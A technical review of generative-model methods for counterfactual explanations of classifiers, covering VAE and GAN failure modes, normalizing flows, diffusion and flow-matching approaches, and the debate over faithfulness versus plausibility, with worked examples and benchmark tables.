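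The one-dimensional argument holds for any data in separate pieces. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proves that, for such data, a continuous generator with a normal latent distribution has a positive probability of producing inputs outside the data, whatever the training algorithm. Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that a generator can reduce this probability by not covering one of the pieces, which replaces some bridges between pieces with missing cases.

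Salmona and colleagues observed both failures on the same data, 50,000 numbers drawn from two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −10 and +10. The VAE produced both groups and many values between them. The GAN left the gap empty but lost parts of the groups. A generator would need a Lipschitz constant of at least e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, to reproduce this distribution exactly. Many GANs are trained with a limit on this constant to keep training stable, and when the researchers limited it to 1, the GAN concentrated on one group. On MNIST 3s and 7s, the VAE again filled the gap, while the GAN avoided it but produced a narrower range of digits.

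In *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues, 2020), a theorem limits the precision of such generators. For a fixed Lipschitz constant, the limit falls as the classes move further apart, and it approaches zero as the number of classes grows, provided the generator still covers them. The generator has to cross the gaps steeply to keep its outputs there rare, so a large Jacobian is a warning sign. The MNIST samples with the largest Jacobians included digits that resembled both a 0 and a 6, and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, they included shoes with unrealistic shapes. Discarding the steepest 20% of samples had these effects:

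| Data | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.2% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 91.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 89.8% | 88.2% | 84.9% |

Precision rose modestly, but recall fell somewhat. The same test could flag suspicious counterfactuals, though Tanielian and colleagues tried it only on random samples.

Another repair is to train a separate generator for each piece of the data, as both Khayatkhoei and colleagues and the ensembles paper propose. This removes the bridge, but also the route that a gradient search takes from one class to the other. The search would have to start in the target class and move back towards the original input, as Zaher and colleagues' method does.

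Bridges matter more for some classes than for others. There may be no real image halfway between a 3 and a 7, but there are many real images of half-smiles. Salmona and colleagues note that nobody knows whether natural images fall into separate groups, and suggest that the success of GANs on faces may mean that faces don't. A counterfactual near the boundary between "smiling" and "not smiling" can then be plausible.

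Diffusion models, which avoided both failures in Salmona and colleagues' tests, can also generate samples in the gaps between nearby groups of data. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained one on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million samples. Some fell between the clusters, where there was no training data. Adding training data or moving the clusters farther apart made such samples rarer. A diffusion model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands sometimes generated hands with extra or missing fingers.

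The cause seems to be that the network learns too smooth a version of the score, the gradient of the log density. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, show that, at a distance δ from a dense region, the model's density is at least

C · exp(−Sδ − ½Lδ²)

where C is the density at the region's edge, S the largest size of the score and L its Lipschitz constant. Since the score is the slope of the log density, a limit on it also limits how fast the density can fall, so the density never reaches zero. Their training method makes the score less smooth, and reduced such samples by at most about a quarter. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) also tries to sharpen the score.

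### Broken rules

The incoherent credit record that REVISE produced shows another kind of error. The client's highest bill in the past six months was 2,240, and the latest was 2,050. The counterfactual for the non-linear classifier lowered the highest bill to 1,549 and raised the latest to 2,060, which is impossible because the latest bill falls within those six months. It also gave the client 1.9 months of high spending.

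A decoder reproduces each feature with some error, and squared error penalises these errors only by size, even if they break a rule such as that a client's latest bill can't exceed their highest. Records where the latest bill is also the highest are most likely to break this rule, because the two numbers should be equal. If the errors in the two numbers are independent and symmetric, half of these records will break the rule after decoding, however small the errors are.

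In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) argue for generative models partly because they help avoid impossible explanations, such as telling an applicant that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan. A good model makes such cases rarer, but the two bills show that it can still produce them.

Rules within a single record are fairly easy to enforce. Joshi and colleagues suggest searching over the inputs with explicit constraints and using the generative model only as a penalty. A designer could also build the rule into the decoder. It would output the latest bill and a gap of zero or more, then add the two to get the highest bill. Or the record could be corrected afterwards by raising the highest bill to 2,060. The classifier would then have to run again, because the correction may reverse its decision.

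Rules about changes are harder, because a data set with one record per person doesn't contain any changes. A 30-year-old with a master's degree is an ordinary case, and so is a 30-year-old without one. But a counterfactual that gives the second person a degree while keeping them 30 asks for something impossible. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, conclude that feasibility is a causal matter, which no model can learn from the data distribution alone. They replace the usual distance with

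Σᵤ d(x′ᵤ, xᵤ) + Σᵥ d(x′ᵥ, 𝔼[xᵥ | the causes of v, as they are in x′])

The first sum covers features with no known causes and compares them with the original. The second covers features with known causes and compares each with the value those causes predict.

Suppose each year of education adds £2,500 to expected income, from £30,000 at 12 years to £40,000 at 16. If a counterfactual raises someone's education from 12 to 16 years, an income of £40,000 adds nothing to the distance, while an income of £30,000 adds £10,000. This keeps education and income consistent, but ignores how the person differs from the average. If someone with 12 years of education already earns £50,000, the closest counterfactual with 16 years of education cuts their income to £40,000.

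In *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation*, Sanchez and Tsaftaris (2022) preserve individual differences by recovering the part of x that its causes don't explain, then changing a cause and generating a new x that keeps that part. Their method requires a known causal graph and labels for every variable, and they tested it with only two variables.

Because the full causal model is rarely known, Mahajan and colleagues also use simpler penalties. If age can't fall, the penalty is max(0, x_age − x′_age). For two features that should rise together, they fit a line with a positive slope and penalise departures from it. When nobody can write down the rules, users label sample counterfactuals as feasible or not, and a VAE learns from the labels. In tests on artificial data and census records, these methods satisfied the constraints better than existing ones.

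Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) combine expert rules with relationships found in the data in *FCx*. One expert rule is that more education requires a higher age. This prevents a counterfactual in which someone gains a master's degree without getting older, but still allows one in which they gain four years of education while ageing one year. They say that FCx guarantees feasibility, but the rules are applied as penalties during training, which make violations less likely without ruling them out.

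To find further relationships, FCx infers a causal graph from statistical tests of independence. It then encourages zero covariance between features that the graph doesn't connect. This is too strict if "doesn't connect" means having no direct arrow between them. Education may affect income only through occupation, for example, and the two will still covary.

### Untrained codes and misleading likelihoods

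A latent search can also reach codes far from any training code, from which the decoder may produce nonsense that the classifier assigns to the target class with high confidence.

One remedy is to keep the code where the latent distribution is dense, for example by penalising ‖z‖², but the densest point of a standard normal distribution isn't typical. Most codes have a length close to √n, where n is the number of coordinates. For n = 20, the density at the origin is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times the density at a distance of √20 ≈ 4.5. Yet only about one random code in 20,000 lies within a distance of 2 of the origin, because that region has so little volume.

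Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues therefore add the penalty β(‖z‖ − √n)², which keeps the code near a sphere of radius √n. This worked better in their experiments than penalising ‖z‖². However, the penalty depends only on the code's length. A code with 4.5 in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere has the right length, but the training codes probably include nothing like it.

A local measure of density can detect such gaps. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that a VAE trained on three clusters also arranged its codes in three groups, so checking the overall length of a code would do little to detect whether it lies between them. Markou and colleagues apply the Local Outlier Factor to the latent codes during training, but they define the score by comparing each counterfactual with other counterfactuals, so a group of equally odd ones could go undetected.

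The density a model assigns to x′ is also an unreliable test of whether x′ resembles the training data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The paper concludes that likelihood alone can't identify which inputs resemble the training data, and that the models seem to capture low-level statistics rather than what an image shows.

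A simple model that treats the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image as independent standard normal numbers has the same weakness. Its log density is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so it is highest at x = 0, which is a plain grey image. A typical image has ‖x‖² ≈ 3,072. Halving the variance of every value lowers ‖x‖² to about 1,536 and raises the log density by about 768.

This undermines the requirement p(x′) ≥ γ when the density comes from such a model, because a search could meet it by removing contrast and detail. Requiring a log density close to that of real images would exclude the grey image. But in the simple model, an image with one value of about 55 and zeros everywhere else has the typical log density, so it would pass.

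## Normalizing flows and diffusion models as replacements

A normalizing flow avoids both an autoencoder's loss of detail and a GAN's inversion errors. It is a generator G whose layers can each be inverted exactly, so every input x has one code z. The inverse of G serves as the encoder E, so the residual x − G(E(x)) is zero, and a latent search starts from the original image, with the man's glasses or the nodule still in it.

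Invertibility also makes it possible to compute a density. If the codes follow a standard normal density p_Z, then

p(x) = p_Z(z) · |det ∂z/∂x|

The determinant corrects for how much G stretches the space around z. If G(z) = 3 + 2z, for example, the input x = 5 has the code z = 1, where the normal density is 0.242. G spreads the codes over twice the length, so the density at x is half that, 0.121.

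Training a flow maximizes the average log density of the training data. A flow that left out self-employed borrowers would give them a density near zero, and their very low log densities would greatly increase the loss. Flows are therefore less likely than GANs to omit whole kinds of case. They still produce bridges between classes, because G is continuous and the normal distribution has no gaps.

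### Diffeomorphic counterfactuals

Dombrowski and colleagues use a flow much as REVISE uses a VAE, but they omit the distance term and stop the search at a chosen confidence, usually 99%. They call the results diffeomorphic counterfactuals, after the mathematical term for a smooth map with a smooth inverse.

Unlike a typical autoencoder, which can only produce points on a thin learned manifold, a flow can produce any input, including adversarial examples. The search stays near the data only because each latent step multiplies the classifier's gradient by J Jᵀ, where J is the Jacobian of the flow's map G from latent space to inputs. Suppose the gradient is equally large in two directions, one along the data manifold and one leading off it, and the singular values of J are 10 along the manifold and 0.1 off it. J Jᵀ then multiplies the gradient by 10² = 100 along the manifold and by 0.1² = 0.01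 off it, so the step along the manifold is 10,000 times as long as the step off it.

This discourages the search from leaving the manifold but does not prevent it. To first order, each direction changes the classifier's output in proportion to σ²g², where σ is the direction's singular value and g is the classifier's gradient along it. Suppose σ is 10 along the manifold and 0.1 off it, and the classifier is 100 times as sensitive off the manifold. The two directions then contribute equally to the new decision, since 10² × 1² = 0.1² × 100², but the step along the manifold is 100 times as long. A viewer would see a realistic change and miss the faint noise that causes half of the change in the classifier's output.

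Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a well-trained flow, the off-manifold factors shrink to zero as the data become thinner. The flow has to squeeze a round cloud of codes onto a thin sheet, so its singular values across the sheet's thickness must be very small. A similar theorem covers autoencoders and GANs, but it assumes that the generator can produce all the data, which many GANs can't do.

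They first tested the method on points along a helix in three dimensions, with the upper and lower halves as the two classes. Over 1,000 successful searches, the median distance from the result to the helix was 2.34 for the plain search and 0.01 for the latent search.

The stretching also changes which inputs count as close. In the two-direction example, moving x by 1 along the manifold takes a change of 0.1 in the code, while moving it by 1 off the manifold takes a change of 10. On CelebA, adversarial examples were very close to their originals in pixels, but their codes were farther from the originals' codes than the counterfactuals' codes were.

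In images, the researchers turned 4s into 9s, made hair blond and enlarged the hearts in chest X-rays. They used support vector machines, which are much simpler classifiers, as oracles. The oracles assigned the target class to counterfactuals more often than to adversarial examples. This is better evidence than agreement from a second neural network, although the oracle for X-rays was right only 70% of the time on real images. The method also works for models that predict a number. When the search raised the number of pedestrians that a network counted in a shopping mall, new figures appeared at the edge of the picture or around dark areas.

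The main drawback of normalizing flows is memory use, because every layer has to be as large as the input. A colour image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million numbers. For such images the researchers used a GAN instead, which reintroduces inversion errors. In a test on smaller images of faces, one GAN reconstruction failed to reproduce a person's arm.

A flow's long code also makes random sampling slow. When the researchers ran the random search behind natural adversarial examples on a flow, it took a median of 15 minutes per image, much longer than gradient steps, and succeeded in 438 of 500 runs.

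### Density as a constraint

Most tables have few enough features that memory is not a problem. *CeFlow* (2023), an early flow method for tables, suggests that its good results come from representing the input exactly.

In 2024, Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, used a flow in place of Artelt and Hammer's mixture of bell curves. Their method, PPCEF, leaves x′ free to move in input space and minimises

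d(x, x′) + λ · [max(0.5 + m − f_y′(x′), 0) + max(γ − p(x′ | y′), 0)]

Here f_y′(x′) is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class, m is a small margin, p is the flow's density within that class, and γ is the median density of the training data. The weight λ is very large, so both conditions take priority over distance. Each penalty drops to zero once x′ meets the corresponding condition. When both are zero, only the distance from x is left to minimize, so the search doesn't push the classifier towards 100% confidence or x′ towards the densest point.

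The median is a strict threshold, since about half the real training cases fall below it. The density penalty may also give little guidance to a search that starts far from the target class, because the density is almost flat there. Six standard deviations from the mean of a standard normal distribution, the slope of the density is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, while the slope of its logarithm is 6. A penalty on the log density would avoid this problem.

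Flows can also generate counterfactuals directly. *DiCoFlex* (2025) trains a flow to model the distribution of counterfactuals for a given x and y′. It uses a flow rather than a GAN or diffusion model because a flow's density can be computed exactly. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) conditions a flow on how much the classifiers in an ensemble agree. A user can then request a counterfactual that most of the classifiers would assign to y′, without retraining the flow.

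A flow trained on image pixels may learn local correlations instead of content. *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines an autoencoder with a flow that models its codes. The method, PLACE, searches for a code z′ that minimises a weighted sum of four terms: PPCEF's classifier penalty, the distance between the codes, the LPIPS distance between the images, and −log p(z′ | y′). The paper compares PLACE with REVISE and with Theobald and colleagues' Clarity on a smile classifier for CelebA faces, where all three methods changed every decision.

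| Method | LPIPS | FID | Euclidean distance | Log density (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.244 | 105.0 | 79.0 | −2,210 |
| REVISE | 0.952 | 442.7 | 265.4 | −1,909 |
| PLACE | 0.210 | 124.3 | 92.7 | −1,951 |

REVISE had the best log density and by far the worst images, so a high density for a code evidently doesn't guarantee a good picture. On MNIST, however, PLACE had the best log density, at −120.7 against −134.1 for Clarity and −135.7 for REVISE, but only PLACE optimises this quantity. Its counterfactuals were also somewhat farther from the originals. The MNIST runs took 0.6 seconds for REVISE, 14.4 for PLACE and 41.1 for Clarity. The paper doesn't report how many images each run covered, so these times only show relative speed.

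### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes a real image x and mixes in random noise ε,

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

and a network learns to predict ε from x_t. As the step t rises, ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the image gradually turns into static. To generate a new image, the model starts from static and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. A single prediction is an average over many possible images and therefore blurry, as with a VAE, but each step settles a little more of the detail. The result is sharp, and training needs no discriminator and is stable. The loss also covers every training image, so the model gains nothing by leaving some out.

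To make a counterfactual, a diffusion method usually adds noise to x up to an intermediate step, then removes it while steering towards the target class. The noise erases fine details first, so pose and layout tend to remain. If the method adds too little noise, the class can't change, and if it adds too much, the result shows a different person. Some details would change even without steering, much as they do when an autoencoder reconstructs an image.

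The steering, called classifier guidance, follows from Bayes' rule:

∇ log p(x_t | y′) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y′ | x_t)

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right. The second is the gradient of the classifier f, which should point towards images of the target class. However, f was trained only on clean images, so its gradient at the noisy image x_t is unreliable. Training a new classifier on noisy images would help, but the explanation would then describe the new classifier instead of f.

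Oueslati and colleagues describe two methods from 2022 that tackled this problem. At every step, DiME runs the diffusion model to the end to estimate a clean image, applies f to that image, and uses the gradient to steer the noisy one. This takes about 1,800 steps per counterfactual. DVCE needs only one pass. According to Sevellec and colleagues, it uses the gradient of a second, adversarially robust classifier, and projects it onto a cone around f's gradient when the two diverge. The second classifier therefore helps determine what the change looks like. FastDiME (2024) estimates the clean image in a single step, which makes it about 20 times as fast as DiME. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) extended diffusion counterfactuals to models that predict a number.

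Oueslati and colleagues' own method, C-VCE, builds a classifier into the diffusion model. A layer in the middle of the network predicts attributes such as "smiling", and the user flips one of them. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the changed attributes c′ and once with the attributes it infers itself, and exaggerates the difference:

(1 + w) · ε(x_t, c′) − w · ε(x_t)

where w sets the strength. A mask, computed from a classifier's gradient, confines the changes to relevant regions. On CelebA smiles, C-VCE changed 97.9% of predictions with an average L1 distance of 0.0156. The figures for L-DVCE, a version of DVCE that works on codes, were 99.8% and 0.0227. A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's images and 3.8% of L-DVCE's.

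Another test added beards to women, who hardly ever have them in CelebA. L-DVCE changed the prediction for 74.8% of the images and C-VCE for only 1.3%. Oueslati and colleagues describe C-VCE's low rate as respecting the data, but it's a drawback for anyone auditing a classifier. L-DVCE's images suggest that the classifier responds to facial hair on a woman's face, which C-VCE can't show because its training data contain almost no such faces.

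### Flow matching

Flow matching keeps the reversibility of a flow but is about as simple to train as a diffusion model. A network learns a velocity v(x_t, t) that carries points from a starting distribution at t = 0 to a target distribution at t = 1. Training draws a starting point a and an end point b, picks a point on the line between them, x_t = (1 − t)a + tb, and minimises

‖v(x_t, t) − (b − a)‖²

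Many such lines can pass through the same point, so the network learns their average direction. Following the velocity from t = 0 to t = 1 produces a sample, and following it backwards recovers the starting point, apart from small numerical errors.

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model to carry normal noise to the codes of a VAE or GAN, conditioned on the class that f predicts. To explain a decision, it runs the model backwards from the input's code under the current class, which removes information about that class, and then forwards under the target class. Because a full "leap" of this kind would replace everything specific to the class, the method takes many small leaps and checks the classifier's prediction after each one. An optional second phase continues past the decision boundary by making the forward steps larger than the backward ones.

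LeapFactual needs only the classifier's predictions, so the classifier can be a random forest or even a person. It also avoids a problem that Cao and colleagues found in gradient searches, where the gradient fades before the code reaches the target class. They compared the methods on Morpho-MNIST, a version of MNIST with tools for measuring the shape of each digit:

| Method | Target class reached | Change in stroke thickness | Change in stroke length |
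|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search on codes | 82.8% | 17.2% | 24.7% |
| Conditional VAE | 94.2% | 8.6% | 30.0% |
| LeapFactual | 98.7% | 8.1% | 21.3% |
| LeapFactual with second phase | 99.1% | 9.0% | 27.3% |

Some change in length is unavoidable, since an 8 needs a longer stroke than a 1. The researchers measured these changes from the VAE's reconstruction, not from the original image, so the table doesn't include what the VAE lost in reconstruction.

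The stopping point mattered considerably in a test on about 18,000 photographs of galaxies. Cao and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a weak classifier trained on a fifth of the data, and used a classifier trained on all of it as an oracle. Without the second phase, the oracle assigned only 47% of the counterfactuals to the target class. After 25 leaps of the second phase it assigned 82%, but the average LPIPS distance from the original rose from 0.065 to 0.132. The counterfactuals made without the second phase follow the weak classifier's boundary more closely, including its mistakes, but those made with it are more useful as training data. Adding the latter raised the weak classifier's accuracy from 81.1% to 82.4%, while adding the former lowered it to 79.7%.

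LeapFactual also handled faces of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, replaced a human in judging whether a face was smiling. Ten leaps changed its answer for 95.7% of 1,024 faces, and twenty for 99.3%. However, StyleGAN3 had generated all the faces, so their codes were known and the test didn't involve GAN inversion. Training the flow took 80 seconds for the digits, two hours for the galaxies and 22 hours for the faces. Cao and colleagues don't report the time per counterfactual.

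Sevellec and colleagues' CounterFlow (October 2026) works directly on pixels and starts from the original image instead of noise. In training, it takes a batch of images that f assigns to one class and a batch that f assigns to another, and pairs each image in the first with the closest in the second, by distance between their VAE codes. The network learns the velocity from one image to its partner, given both classes. A second loss takes a small step along the predicted velocity and penalises the result if f doesn't assign it to the target class. After training, CounterFlow makes a counterfactual in 40 steps from x, without a VAE or a search.

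On CIFAR-10, Sevellec and colleagues compared CounterFlow with FastDiME and with C3LT, a GAN method that needs separate models for each pair of classes. CounterFlow changed every decision, compared with 99% for C3LT and 16% for FastDiME. Its FID to real images of the target class was 62.5, against 115.0 for C3LT. FastDiME's result is weak evidence about diffusion in general, because the test used diffusion models pretrained on other natural images, which may not suit 32 × 32 pixel images.

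On CIFAR-10, CounterFlow used 1.73 billion arithmetic operations per counterfactual, C3LT used 3.93 billion, and FastDiME used about 900 times as many as CounterFlow. On MNIST, CounterFlow changed 99.6% of decisions, using 175 million operations per counterfactual. LeapFactual used only 0.86 million and stayed closer to the original class, but its images resembled the target class less than the other methods' images did.

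### Problems that remain

Methods that work on an autoencoder's codes lose whatever detail the autoencoder loses. PLACE can't preserve a nodule that its autoencoder fails to encode, however good the flow is, and C-VCE is likewise limited by the VAE of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Sevellec and colleagues left LeapFactual out of their CIFAR-10 comparison partly because the VAE's reconstruction errors would have dominated the results. CounterFlow avoids this problem by working directly on pixels, but they tested it only on small images and lacked the computing resources to train it on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs.

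Researchers still have to choose how to measure distance from the original. The distance between a flow's codes is one option, but training constrains only the density, so two flows with exactly the same density can assign different distances to the same pair of inputs. When Dombrowski and colleagues added REVISE's distance term to their search, the images stayed closer to the originals, but the support vector machine agreed with the new class less often. CounterFlow pairs its training images by the distance between their VAE codes. None of its published scores compares a counterfactual with its own original, so it's hard to tell how well the pairing preserves individual images.

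With a stronger generator, more of the explanation can also come from the generator rather than from f. When Sevellec and colleagues trained CounterFlow without the loss that uses f's output, it learned only how images in one predicted class differ from those in another, yet it still changed 68.9% of decisions. In the complete version, f's prediction often flipped early on the way from x to x′, and the remaining steps made the image more typical of the target class. Much of the visible difference between x and x′ was therefore not needed to change the decision.

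## Whether the explanation describes the classifier or the generative model

CounterFlow adds changes that the classifier f doesn't need in order to change its decision. A generative model can also leave out changes to which f responds strongly. This is the basis of the main objection to using one:

1. The search can return only what the generator can produce.
2. The classifier may rely on features that the generator can't produce.
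3. Validity and plausibility don't test which features the classifier relies on.
4. A counterfactual can therefore be valid and plausible and still hide the real reason for a decision.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* describes the problem as using one black box to explain another. A viewer can't tell whether the counterfactual image reflects the classifier's decision boundary or the kinds of images the generator tends to produce.

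The first premise holds strictly only when the search is over the codes of an autoencoder or GAN. Reconstruction penalties and normalizing flows make other inputs less likely to be chosen but don't rule them out.

### A mark of four pixels

Suppose that in a set of scanned digits, every 7 has a white mark of four pixels in one corner and no 9 does. A classifier that separates 9s from 7s learns the score

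s(x) = 20m + 6t − 5

where m is the mean brightness of the four pixels, from 0 to 1, and t describes the digit's shape, from 0 for a typical 9 to 1 for a typical 7. The probability of a 7 is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The autoencoder has dropped the mark, as autoencoders tend to do with small features, so its outputs always have a black corner.

An ordinary 9 has a score of −5. A latent search can change only t, and the prediction flips once t passes 5/6. At t = 1, the result is a clean 7 with a probability of 73%. It is valid, looks plausible, and is reproduced well by the autoencoder. A reader shown this result would conclude that f relies on the digit's shape. But adding the mark to the 9 without changing its shape raises the score to 15, which makes a 7 almost certain. A plain search would quickly find the mark, because brightening its four pixels by just over 0.25 each, a Euclidean distance of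 about 0.5, is enough to flip the prediction.

A search with a reconstruction penalty could return either the faint mark or a change of shape, depending on the penalty's weight, α. The mark adds 0.25 to the squared distance and 0.25α to the penalty. If a change of shape must alter 40 pixels completely to change the classification, it adds 40 to the squared distance. The search then returns the mark until α reaches about 160.

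One safeguard is to check that f gives similar outputs for an original image x and its reconstruction G(E(x)). The 9 passes this check because it has no mark for the reconstruction to remove. A marked 7 also passes if the check compares only predicted classes, because its score falls from 21 to 1 but stays positive. Its probability, however, drops from almost 100% to 73%. The check therefore has to compare scores and include images from the target class.

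Suppose a stray mark lands on a 9, which f then labels as a 7. As with the lost nodule, f already labels the reconstruction as a 9, so the search stops at once. If the method adds the residual back, every candidate keeps the mark, the score never falls below 15, and the search fails. This failure shows that something outside the decoder's control determines the decision.

### Faithfulness to what the classifier has learned

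Altmeyer and colleagues' example of a 9 turned into a 7 shows the same difficulty with a trained network. The network classified about 95% of test digits correctly, and the researchers had done nothing to make it robust. The plain search, Schut and colleagues' low-uncertainty search, and REVISE produced three very different images. REVISE's was a convincing 7, but it depended on a VAE as well as on the network. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that every valid counterfactual agrees with the classifier's prediction by definition, so agreement can't show which image explains the network best.

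They therefore define faithfulness in the same way as plausibility, but use the target-class distribution implied by the classifier instead of the real one. A faithful counterfactual is a draw from this distribution, x′ ~ p_θ(x | y′), where θ denotes the classifier's weights.

To obtain this distribution, they use the logit of the target class, the raw score that the network computes before converting scores into probabilities. They define the energy ℰ(x | y′) as minus this logit and take p_θ(x | y′) to be proportional to e^(−ℰ). An input with a higher score for "7" thus counts as more typical of what the network has learned about 7s. To draw samples, they start from random noise and repeat

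x_{j+1} = x_j − (ε²/2) ∇ℰ(x_j | y′) + ε r_j

where r_j is fresh normal noise and ε sets the step size. With many very small steps, the points come to follow p_θ. The unfaithfulness of x′ is its average distance to a set of such samples, just as their implausibility score is its average distance to real members of the class.

For the classifier that uses the mark, samples of a 7 would have a bright mark, so a clean 7 would score as less faithful than the same 7 with the mark added.

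### ECCCo

The method built on this definition is called ECCCo, for Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals. It minimises

ℓ(f(x′), y′) + λ₁ d(x, x′) + λ₂ ℰ(x′ | y′) + λ₃ Ω(x′)

The first two terms are the same as in the plain search. The energy term keeps moving x′ towards inputs that are typical of the class according to the classifier, so in the example it would brighten the mark well beyond 0.25.

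The last term, Ω, discourages inputs about which the classifier is unsure. It uses conformal prediction, which sets some labelled data aside and finds a cut-off that the true class reaches in, say, 90% of cases. For a new input, conformal prediction lists every class that reaches the cut-off. If the cut-off is a probability of 30%, an input with 50% for "9" and 45% for "7" gets both classes, while an input with 95% for "7" gets only "7". Ω is a smooth penalty on the length of this list.

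ECCCo+, a variant of ECCCo, searches only along the data's main directions of variation. This amounts to using a simple linear autoencoder, so ECCCo+ brings back a mild form of the restriction ECCCo was meant to avoid.

Altmeyer and colleagues tested the methods on eight data sets. The table gives the unfaithfulness and then the implausibility of valid counterfactuals for California house prices and MNIST digits. Lower is better for both measures. The house scores are Euclidean distances and the digit scores measure structural differences between images, so the two aren't comparable. The joint energy ensemble consists of networks also trained to assign lower energy to real inputs than to inputs they generate. LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network.

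| Method | Houses, ordinary ensemble | Houses, joint energy ensemble | Digits, simple network | Digits, LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 4.04 / 1.13 | 1.71 / 0.99 | 0.247 / 0.344 | 0.249 / 0.335 |
| Low-uncertainty search | 4.00 / 1.15 | 1.59 / 1.10 | 0.247 / 0.303 | 0.250 / 0.289 |
| REVISE | 3.96 / 0.58 | 1.39 / 0.59 | 0.248 / 0.301 | 0.248 / 0.301 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 / 1.94 | 1.40 / 0.69 | 0.243 / 0.420 | 0.248 / 0.387 |
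| ECCCo+ | 3.88 / 1.20 | 1.28 / 0.60 | 0.246 / 0.306 | 0.248 / 0.310 |

For the ordinary ensemble on the housing data, ECCCo reduced unfaithfulness by 9% compared with the plain search but raised implausibility by 72%. REVISE halved implausibility but reduced unfaithfulness by only 2%. Altmeyer and colleagues interpret this to mean that the ensemble has learned an implausible representation of the data, which ECCCo's counterfactuals reveal and REVISE's hide.

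REVISE was as faithful as ECCCo with the joint energy ensemble. More generally, the researchers found that REVISE ranks higher on faithfulness when the classifier has learned more plausible representations. A generator misrepresents a classifier to the extent that the two have learned different things, so the objection may matter little for a classifier that has learned the data well.

The results for digits are much weaker. The largest gap in unfaithfulness is 0.005, or about 2%, and three methods tie on LeNet-5. REVISE also has a better implausibility score than ECCCo+ on both digit classifiers, although the researchers thought ECCCo+'s images looked much better.

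The table leaves out failed searches. On houses, REVISE reached the target class for 74% of cases with the ordinary ensemble and 62% with the joint energy one, while ECCCo always succeeded. On Fashion-MNIST, REVISE succeeded for only 10% to 16% of images, compared with at least 91% for ECCCo. One would expect this if the decoder often can't produce inputs that the classifier assigns to the target class. The search settings may also have contributed, since the researchers had seen REVISE do better on digits with larger steps.

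In the later dissertation *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) concluded that "inducing plausibility at all costs is a misguided paradigm". The worry is that convincing pictures can make people trust an untrustworthy model. *Looking in the mirror* (2025), which proposes a method for image classifiers, likewise cites the view that faithfulness should come before plausibility.

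### What the faithfulness score depends on

A classifier's predictions don't determine its distribution p_θ. Class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function h(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but multiplies the density e^(−ℰ) by e^(h(x)). Two classifiers that give identical probabilities for every possible input can therefore have different "faithful" counterfactuals. Joint energy training pushes h toward a sensible function, while ordinary training mostly leaves it unconstrained, so an ordinary network's score may partly depend on whatever h training happened to produce.

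The sampling also matters. The formula above pairs noise of 0.01 with a gradient step of 0.00005, but Altmeyer and colleagues follow common practice and use a step of 1. This approximately samples from p_θ raised to the power of 20,000, so the samples cluster at the peaks of the logit and show little of the distribution's variety.

Two rows in the paper's appendix suggest how much such choices can matter. Both report results for a version of ECCCo without the energy term, on the housing data with the ordinary ensemble. They agree on implausibility, uncertainty, distance from the original, sparsity and validity, so they appear to come from the same search. Yet one has an unfaithfulness of 1.24 and the other 4.05. The samples or the distance must differ, and the gap is far larger than any between methods on that ensemble. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the choice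 of distance, and that the sampling needs gradients, so their measure doesn't work for a decision tree.

Other ways of measuring faithfulness have similar problems. *GRAIL* (2026) explains classifiers of time series by regenerating parts of the input, and lets the user choose the generator. According to the paper, a more powerful generator can raise measured faithfulness without improving the explanation of the classifier. Its own generator was poorly calibrated on the kinds of data where its explanations scored as most faithful. *GRAIL* therefore tests the generator directly by checking how often real observations fall within its predicted ranges.

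### The case for realistic inputs

Limiting explanations to realistic inputs is a legitimate way to study how the classifier behaves on the cases it will receive in use. Researchers have debated this restriction in more detail for Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features by replacing some of them and measuring how the output changes. If n features arise from d underlying variables, real data satisfy n − d constraints. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) objects that the usual replacements combine values from different cases and break these constraints.

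*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label images with many random black pixels as "dog". If an explanation method blacks out pixels in a photograph of a dog, the explanation may mostly describe how the classifier reacts to black pixels.

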